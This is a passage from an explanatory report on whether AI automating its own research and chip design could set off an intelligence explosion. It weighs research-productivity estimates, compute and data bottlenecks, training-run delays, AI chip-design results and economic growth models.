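Here ε (epsilon) is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The 6.5 comes from past models, which typically gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. One point is therefore worth roughly 15% more compute or, equivalently, 15% better algorithms. The calculation uses 1 for r because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

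The threshold for ε is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15%. Suppose researchers improve their algorithms enough to gain one point. With r at 1, they now need 15% more research effort to keep the same pace, because they have used up some of the easier ideas. Progress holds steady or speeds up if the better model makes them at least 15% more productive. Otherwise it slows, unless the company adds people or chips. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to keep up the pace without more people or chips.

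Nobody has measured ε directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey as the gain over those 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

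The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Anthropic expects. It also describes people's work, and labour is only one input to research, so the gain in research as a whole should be smaller. Both points suggest the true gain per point was below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported informally came from stronger internal models, so the gain per point may not have risen much.

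The 15% threshold is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on r being 1. That value is based on a tripling of efficiency in pretraining alone, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Ho that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages are counted. In the same formula, this estimate raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. But growth in research inputs has probably accelerated too, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a METR note, two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.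 Because r is so uncertain, the gap between 9% and 15% is weak evidence that the loop is not yet sustaining itself.

The choice of scale, at least, does not affect the answer. Ord warns that the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. Chess programs, for instance, have improved at a roughly constant rate in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent. If Epoch AI doubled every model's score on its index, each point would help researchers half as much, but the same improvement in algorithms would add twice as many points, so the two changes would cancel out.

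Passing the test would not guarantee that the acceleration would last or spread. AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of training than others. If AI makes one of two equally costly steps almost free, the total cost only halves until somebody improves the other. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" in AI progress, which could look like the start of an explosion and then fade.

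The feedback also needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so progress could speed up in work that a computer can check but not in most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still broaden if the faster research led, for example, to systems that learn from much less data.

### More researchers or better ones

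The step from L to C × A also assumes that having twice as many AI researchers is the same as having researchers who are twice as good. Strictly, the step works only if A measures how efficiently a system of fixed ability uses compute when it runs. But the estimates of r for AI research mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a system, and the two kinds of efficiency can improve at different rates. If someone gets the same performance from a model half the size, running it takes half as much compute. Training it takes only a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs less data, so training efficiency doubles twice while the workforce doubles only once. Other improvements reduce only the compute needed to run a model, and Eth and Davidson expect running and training efficiency to grow at roughly similar rates overall. The one direct comparison they cite supports this.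 In image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a model halved every 15 months and the compute needed to train one halved every 16.

A developer can also use a gain in training efficiency to train a better model instead of a cheaper one. Nobody knows how many extra copies the better model would be worth. Ord points out that the usual equations describe what he calls a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows while their intelligence stays the same, rather than a true intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Chan and colleagues add that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case better AI would be worth more than the equations imply.

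Tadepalli sees the same fact as a reason for caution. If extra copies can't make up for missing abilities, a loop that produces only more copies will stall. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The Jones model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

His alternative divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. AI can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. "Capability" means the share AI can do, and "efficiency" means how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. If the numbers of people and chips are fixed, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. The slower of the two determines the pace, however fast the other improves.

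Efficiency gains alone would not keep research speeding up, because the tasks still done by humans would limit total output. At the value Tadepalli uses for how well one task can substitute for another, even unlimited AI labour on half the tasks could raise total research output only about sixfold. With 90% of the tasks automated, the limit would be about 370-fold. Capability gains alone would not be enough either, because a model that can do more kinds of work still runs on the same chips, so developers would have to divide a fixed amount of AI labour among more tasks.

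Each requirement has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly improvement (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons, attributing 46% of their growth to software and the rest to extra compute. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needed people. This gives an r of 3.45.

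To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Efficiency was above 1 in 56% of them and capability in 85%, but both were above 1 in only 49%. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was lower than capability in 80% of the draws. The faster growth in time horizons that METR reported in November 2026 would raise the capability figure, but that would make no difference if efficiency was already the limit.

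Efficiency is also the less certain input. In one of Tadepalli's sources, based on the prices of openly available models, the compute needed for a fixed score on a science test falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. In another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training, efficiency improves by just 9% a year. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fastest fifth. AI companies must know far more than outsiders about how quickly their running costs are falling, so they could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the figures.

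The high capability figure is somewhat doubtful because it is based on 96 tasks, mostly in software, and on the assumption that only a task's length makes it hard for AI. An experienced person may need only ten minutes to decide which research direction to pursue, but models are still much worse at that than at long programming jobs. If such decisions prove hard to automate, the share of work left to people will shrink more slowly than the time horizons imply.

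The model also never reaches full automation, because some human tasks always remain. If AI took over the last of them, the capability requirement would disappear and the efficiency requirement would become the original condition, with r barely above 1. The model also only partly solves the problem of the students and Radford. Tadepalli counts any improvement at a task AI can already do as efficiency, so within a single task enough poor work still adds up to excellent work. An AI with better judgement than any human researcher would count only as a more efficient one, which rules out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. Finally, the model includes compute for running the AI researchers but none for their experiments, an omission that Tadepalli calls critical.

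## What could hold the software loop back?

The test of whether r exceeds 1 compares the growing AI workforce with the growing difficulty of research. It leaves out researchers' need for chips to run experiments, data to train models and time for training to finish, and the possibility that AI may be unable to do some of their tasks. Any of these could stop progress from speeding up even if r were well above 1. In a note on the economics of recursive self-improvement, METR (2026) lists shortages of data and compute among the reasons an acceleration might start and then fade.

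### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually test a new training method by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. This takes many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The number of chips stays fixed in the software loop, so a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

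The extra researchers would still help if careful thought could replace some of the experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a company would raise its ratio of compute to staff to get the same output at the lowest cost. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, where extra drivers are useless without extra buses.

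A standard formula for total research effort, F, combines research compute, K, and labour, L:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The table shows how many times larger F becomes when the number of researchers grows and compute stays the same, with researchers and compute weighted equally.

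| Researchers multiplied by | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

The σ = 1 column follows the square-root formula that Cotra used. With σ at 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the company runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what the software loop would need in each case for progress to keep speeding up. If σ is above 1, r still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. With equal weights, r would have to be above 2, higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, the extra labour soon stops helping, and progress could keep speeding up only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this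 fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of headcount, pay, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over this period. In their baseline estimate, σ is 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% that pay rose relative to the price of compute. If that is right, labour and compute can easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop.

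The alternative version assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Progress then depends on how many of these experiments a company can run, rather than on how much compute it has. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that people could not replace the experiments. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the final training run in the same proportion, so the company could still run only as many experiments per frontier model as before.

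Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio, 90%. A wrong ratio would cancel out of the estimate if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. The result for frontier experiments is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of those experiments never changed. The baseline is also not robust. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold.

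The best reply to the compute objection is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs. More research may improve these predictions. If a run a thousandth of the size were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, any fixed saving in compute is a one-off gain that leaves σ and the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To get more than a one-off gain, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation. Some improvements also need few experiments. For example, AI has already found a faster way to multiply matrices, and such a method only has to be checked for correctness.

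Extrapolation is hardest for methods that work only at scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Past that limit, further improvements add nothing until the company gets more chips. If reality were close to this, fixed compute would hold back progress even if researchers never needed to run an experiment.

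AI companies could largely settle the question. The cleanest test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive, and suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either one alone brought little but doubling both brought a lot, σ would be low. Company records could help to decide between the two versions if they showed how large an experiment had to be before the company trusted its result, and whether that size grew with the company's best models.

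### Data and checkable answers

Language models learned most of what they know from text written by people. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, new internet data will arrive too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. Experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate a task to a system that is already better at it than they are.

This is much less of a problem for tasks with checkable answers. A model can attempt a mathematics problem or a piece of code thousands of times while a computer marks each attempt, and training then strengthens whatever led to the successes. Nobody has to write out the solutions, so the supply of practice depends on the number of good problems and the compute for attempting them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says optimists expect automated researchers to go further, creating practice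 data and training environments for their successors within months and discovering how to learn as efficiently as people do. Others quoted there think this overlooks many difficulties.

Results in AI research are easier to check than those in most fields, since an agent can change some training code and see whether the model learns faster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel therefore expects AI to progress in this field as it did in mathematics, where it went from doing sums unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes Patel's argument that AI is especially good at finding easy gains through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

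But research ideas are often harder to check than proofs. Anyone can measure a code speedup in minutes, while the value of a new network design may become clear only after a large training run. Compute therefore again limits how much AI systems can practice on such ideas. Biology is harder still, because the feedback comes from slow, noisy experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two views of how much data matters. The first is that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data. Filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time boost, but AI might be able to produce much more of the practice material used in later training. The second is that most algorithmic improvements get more out of the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck. On either view, a data shortage seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop the software loop, because the loop depends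 mainly on skills for which practice material is plentiful.

The choice of measure could also make the loop look more powerful than it is. Ord notes that some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system's error rate halves, the time between its mistakes doubles, and if it reaches perfect accuracy, that time becomes infinite. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be unable to learn continually or to work from few examples.

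### When AI improves only part of the work

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would arise because AI probably helps most with the parts of model training that are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. In their simplest case, training needs two processes whose compute costs add up, and AI improves only one of them. If the efficiencies of the two are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A is given by

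$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose the process AI can improve starts out using 90% of the compute and the other process uses 10%. Suppose also, generously, that the first process takes a year to double in efficiency, and that each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before.

| Doubling of the improvable process | Months it takes | Overall efficiency afterwards | Overall growth at a yearly rate |
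|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 1.8 | 1.8-fold |
| Second | 9 | 3.1 | 2.0-fold |
| Third | 6.8 | 4.7 | 2.1-fold |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 6.4 | 2.1-fold |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 7.8 | 1.9-fold |
| Sixth | 2.8 | 8.8 | 1.6-fold |

For the first two years or so, overall progress speeds up, and an observer could reasonably think an explosion had begun. Progress then slows, even though AI is still improving its own part faster and faster, because the process it isn't improving now takes most of the compute. Overall efficiency can never exceed ten times its starting level.

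Adding more AI researchers would not necessarily help. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will prevent a runaway loop, with more waste and repetition as a company adds agents and compute. It draws on the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence made the next one harder.

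A growth spurt ends only if nobody improves the process that is holding it back. Once AI has sped up everything else, a company has a strong reason to move its people and chips to the remaining process, and its newer models may be able to help there too. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. That result shows only what could happen in principle, because nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. One spurt might also lead straight into the next, and outsiders could then find it difficult to distinguish a series of spurts from a single acceleration until the next spurt failed to happen.

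### Training runs take time

A better training method does not produce better AI researchers until somebody has trained a model with it. Ord explains that the usual equations leave out this delay, because they treat AI progress as smooth, with every gain feeding back at once. He compares the process to a microphone that howls because it picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, which gets louder each time it goes round. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second.

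The generation time, or the time one pass through the loop takes, depends on what the loop improves. An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, a new pretraining method takes months to produce benefits, and a successor to today's most advanced lithography could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes a good researcher. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its tools to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

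The distinction matters most for the claim that capability could approach infinity by a fixed date. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the capability gained in it. Ord proves that this happens only if both of these hold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

For capability to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and their gains have to add up without limit. If only finitely many rounds fit in before that date, and each brings a finite gain, capability will still be finite. Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps within a finite distance or time.

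Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds of improvement shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit, so even huge gains in each round would not be enough. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, their total length is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1/n are enough. Runaway growth to infinity therefore depends far more on shortening the rounds than on enlarging the gains.

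Solomonoff's example, in which AI researchers keep speeding up the computers they run on, meets both conditions. The speed doubles in each round, and the rounds take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total. Now suppose no round can take less than three months, about the length of a long training run today.

| Speed reached | Years without a minimum | Years with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
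| 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 64 times | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 512 times | 3.99 | 5 |
| 8,192 times | 3.9995 | 6 |

At the end of year four, the speed is 32 times its starting value instead of infinite. From then on it doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth but still a 16-fold gain every year. If the gains also grew, from twofold in one round to fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold in the next three, capability would rise 1,024-fold in a single year, even with no round shorter than three months. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion should naturally be expected to grow this way, faster than exponentially but without ever reaching infinity.

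A minimum length for each round would still disrupt the calculation in which progress became ten times as fast within about a year and a half. By the ninth doubling in that calculation, efficiency doubles every two weeks. If improvements could enter only through a new three-month training run, each run would have to bring about six doublings, a 64-fold gain, and the AI systems planning it would be no better than the last finished model. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. Developers can improve a finished model repeatedly with further training, and they can use more efficient methods to reach a given capability with a shorter run. But any part of an efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much either approach can help.

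Ord suggests that progress might begin at a human pace, then speed up as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. It would settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds reached their minimum length, then level off as the system ran out of room for improvement. It could level off far short of perfect intelligence, because the best possible neural network might be much less capable than another design on the same chips, or because the training data might lack the necessary information. But even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, and Ord thinks that could be dangerous enough.

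His result also means that an r above 1 over the past few years is evidence that growth is heading for infinity but can't establish it, because that depends on the entire future course of the loop. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for later training on checkable tasks.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

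In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He still expects extremely fast progress compared with nearly any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

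Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, summarises its arguments. AI can automate only short chunks of research. Each increase in capability speeds up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute, and progress shows no sign yet of accelerating. In a follow-up, Naam argues that large groups of agents are less effective than many people believe. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion, though they find that AI progress has accelerated. They also find that each unit of progress has taken more research spending, and that new ideas are probably getting harder to come up with.

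Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, the group Cunningham and colleagues belong to. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply a much smaller shortfall than the chart shows. In those figures, the gain is about 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the threshold is about 15%, so the loop would need to be a little under twice as strong to reach it.

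A shortfall of five to ten times is possible with more pessimistic inputs. The 9% is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that is only 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop about three and a half to seven times too weak. If labour were also only half of what research needs, the shortfall would double. But if efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the 9% gain is already enough. Naam's figure is therefore within the range that the evidence allows, but towards the pessimistic end, and the range is too wide to rely on a single number.

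He also wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration. In November, METR's report on Anthropic found that progress there had probably doubled in speed, though the cause is disputed and the increase across all developers is smaller. He is right that past progress took exponentially more resources, but research labour is one of those resources, and the software loop would supply it automatically. The loop could not supply compute, so this argument depends on the same unknown elasticity of substitution.

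Every estimate of the loop's present strength describes research that still involves people, and this is the largest uncertainty. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If their share falls to a twentieth, the limit doubles, and if it falls to zero, the limit disappears. The last steps of automation could therefore speed up research much more than the early ones, unless experiments and training runs impose a limit first.

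## What changes if AI also designs better chips?

In the software loop, AI researchers share a fixed stock of chips, and a shortage of compute for experiments could hold them back no matter how many there are. Better chips would ease that shortage, because the same fabs and electricity would support more experiments and more AI researchers, some of whom could work on the next generation of chips. New chips take much longer to arrive than new software, but past research on chips has produced far more improvement for the effort than research on AI methods.

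### How people design a chip

Better chips come partly from better manufacturing, which yields smaller and more reliable transistors, and partly from better design. Designers start with a specification and choose an architecture, which is the overall arrangement of processors, memory and connections. They then describe the circuits in code called RTL. Software translates this code into logic gates, and engineers arrange the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them. Along the way, they check that the circuit does what it should and adjust it until every signal arrives in time. Finally, they send the finished design to a fab, a step called tape-out.

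Google tried to automate part of the layout work with AlphaChip, described in *Nature* in 2021. The system learned by trial and error where to place a chip's largest blocks, such as its memories, and Google claimed superhuman results. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) objected that the *Nature* paper withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce the results. He reported that two independent evaluations had supplied the missing information and found the method worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting changes that make it worse.

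Google replied that one of those evaluations had skipped AlphaChip's pre-training, in which it practises on other chips, and had used much less compute. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google says a *Nature* investigation found entirely in its favour, and the chip company MediaTek has announced it will use AlphaChip. But an expert who had praised the work in *Nature* retracted his commentary, and Markov maintains that Google has addressed none of the major concerns. Another critic told Communications of the ACM that Google could win the argument by running public benchmarks itself. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, have released suitable benchmarks with *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023).

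Commercial use suggests that AlphaChip is useful, but not that it is better than the alternatives. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six newer methods for the same step on 20 circuits and found the power use, speed and area of the final designs unsatisfactory.

### Agents that use the design tools

Most of the newer systems are language-model agents that write circuit code and use conventional design software to check and optimise it. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which sell this software, all offer such agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that the agents' work must still pass the older tools' checks. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies are now building a specialised model to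 operate these tools.

AI agents' dependence on older tools may be a strength. In the tests in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), the most promising method combined commercial agents with high-level synthesis, in which software generates circuit code from a more abstract program. Human designers have been slow to adopt this technique, partly out of habit and partly because the generated code is hard to work with. Agents aren't held back by habit, and they can read and refine the code.

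Agents can also carry a design through most of the stages. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a system that took an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI models, from concept to layout in 80 hours. An earlier version, from around the end of 2025, had weaknesses in architecture and timing and needed very precise specifications. Neither that layout nor Frostbite, a start-up's processor designed by AI agents, has been tested as a physical chip. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that in tests before manufacture Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an "in-order core", a simple processor that carries out instructions strictly in sequence. The lead fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned. The fastest processors don't work in strict sequence, so this comparison doesn't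 show how Frostbite would perform against them.

The best evidence from a physical chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) says that its own models sped up parts of the work, and that the partners went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest such cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months, counted from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. According to ServeTheHome (2026), the nine months began with the first circuit code, so the two figures are compatible.

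It is unclear how much of this speed came from AI, as Tom's Hardware pointed out when the companies announced the chip. Nobody built the same chip without AI for comparison. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says each engineer can launch hundreds of agents to verify circuits, fix their timing and reduce their area. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also quotes his warning that this is "a lot less straightforward" than using agents to write ordinary code. The only published measurements show fairly small gains. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI reduced the area of two important parts of the chip by 8% and 10%. Shan and colleagues regard the short schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an unusually strong team.

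OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt at peak throughput on its finished Jalapeño chip as on the systems it used for comparison. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers and the tests used short, simple requests. Work per watt matters because, by their account, electricity for data centres limits OpenAI more than money does. A chip that does 1.7 times the work per watt can support 1.7 times as many AI researchers on the same power supply. It would not shorten training runs, however. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) explains that OpenAI did not design the chip for training new models and still depends heavily on Nvidia and others.

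AI may have made a larger difference after the first chips came back from the fab. A new chip is of little use until someone writes low-level programs for it, which has traditionally given established designs a large advantage. OpenAI's coding agents now write many of these programs. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double in some settings in less than two weeks, with no change to the chip. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's measured performance to within 5%. This makes many design ideas almost as easy to check as software, but most manufacturing research has no comparable tool.

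### How software, chips and money feed each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these feedbacks in one model of the economy. In the model, the amount of work AI can do, or "AI labour", is the product of three quantities: how efficiently software uses compute, how much compute a dollar buys, and how many dollars go into chips.

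AI labour also increases all three. It improves software and chips by doing research. It raises the output of the whole economy by doing ordinary work and by improving other technologies, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. The additional chips then do more research and more ordinary work. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if

$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\beta_A} > 1$$

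Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI has taken over. The subscript Y stands for the production of goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for research on all other technology. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in its field, as in the Jones model. With no crowding among researchers, 1/β equals r. The share of income that goes to owners of capital is α, so 1 − α is the share that goes to workers.

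Each term gives the number of further doublings of AI labour that a single doubling produces by one route. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in hardware research, doubling AI labour raises total research effort in that field by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. With β_H at 0.2, this increase doubles the compute that a dollar buys, so AI labour doubles again. The last term contains 1 − α because better general technology also encourages companies to add ordinary machinery, which raises output further.

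Davidson and colleagues' values are 1 for β_S, 0.2 for β_H and 3.1 for β_A, with a labour share of 0.6. The condition becomes

$$f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1$$

| Where AI takes over tasks | Calculation | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, in equal proportion | 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 1 ÷ (1 + 5) | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 1 ÷ 5 | 20% |
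| Software research only | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

These values put r for software at exactly 1, so even complete automation of software research only just reaches the threshold. Any automation elsewhere then takes the total above it. Automating a task in hardware research counts five times as much as automating one in the production of goods. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues for a wider audience, gives the figure as "about ten times", but that is closer to the comparison with research on other technologies.

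The effect of automation increases steeply near the threshold for explosive growth. In the model, automating 8% of tasks everywhere doubles long-run growth, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive.

In the main simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. With this much automation, the left-hand side of the condition is about 1.33, well above 1, and output mathematically becomes infinite within six years. The simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, which is already very fast. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022.

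Crossing the threshold by a small margin would have much less dramatic effects. For a rough estimate, we can treat everything as a single loop with r equal to the left-hand side, and assume the first doubling of AI labour takes one year. If r is 1.33, each doubling takes about 84% as long as the last, and the curve reaches infinity after a little over six years. Automating 14% of tasks everywhere gives an r of about 1.06. Each doubling then takes 96% as long as the last, and the curve takes 28 years to reach infinity. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to get there.

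### The weight on Moore's law

Hardware research contributes about two thirds of the total when AI automates 13% of tasks everywhere. The low thresholds therefore depend mostly on β_H, which Davidson and colleagues base on the history of chip progress. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years for decades. The number of researchers has grown far more slowly than chip performance. At a β_H of 0.2, research effort has to double only every ten years to keep performance doubling every two years.

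Nobody knows whether future chip research will be this productive. The next table shows how the thresholds change if each doubling of hardware research brings fewer than five doublings of performance and everything else stays the same.

| Doublings of chip performance per doubling of research | Share needed everywhere | Software and hardware research only | Hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|
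| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 39% | 100% | impossible |

The main simulation's result still holds in the bottom row, because full automation of software research provides nearly all of the total required. But the total would fall from 1.33 to 1.08, and the wait would lengthen from six years to about 21, by the same rough calculation as before.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from the same historical ratio of about 5. It lowers this to 3, assuming that people's thinking makes up 60% of what goes into hardware research, and equipment and other inputs make up the rest. It then doubles the figure to 6, because extra compute can also train a more capable model, and reduces it to about 4, because the easier discoveries come first. It makes a final reduction, of unspecified size, because experts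 believe the current kind of chip is nearing its limits. The result is still well above 1, but the doubling and both later reductions are rough judgements. The estimate is also not independent support for the economic model, because Davidson works at Forethought and the note draws on mathematical work by two of his co-authors, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden.

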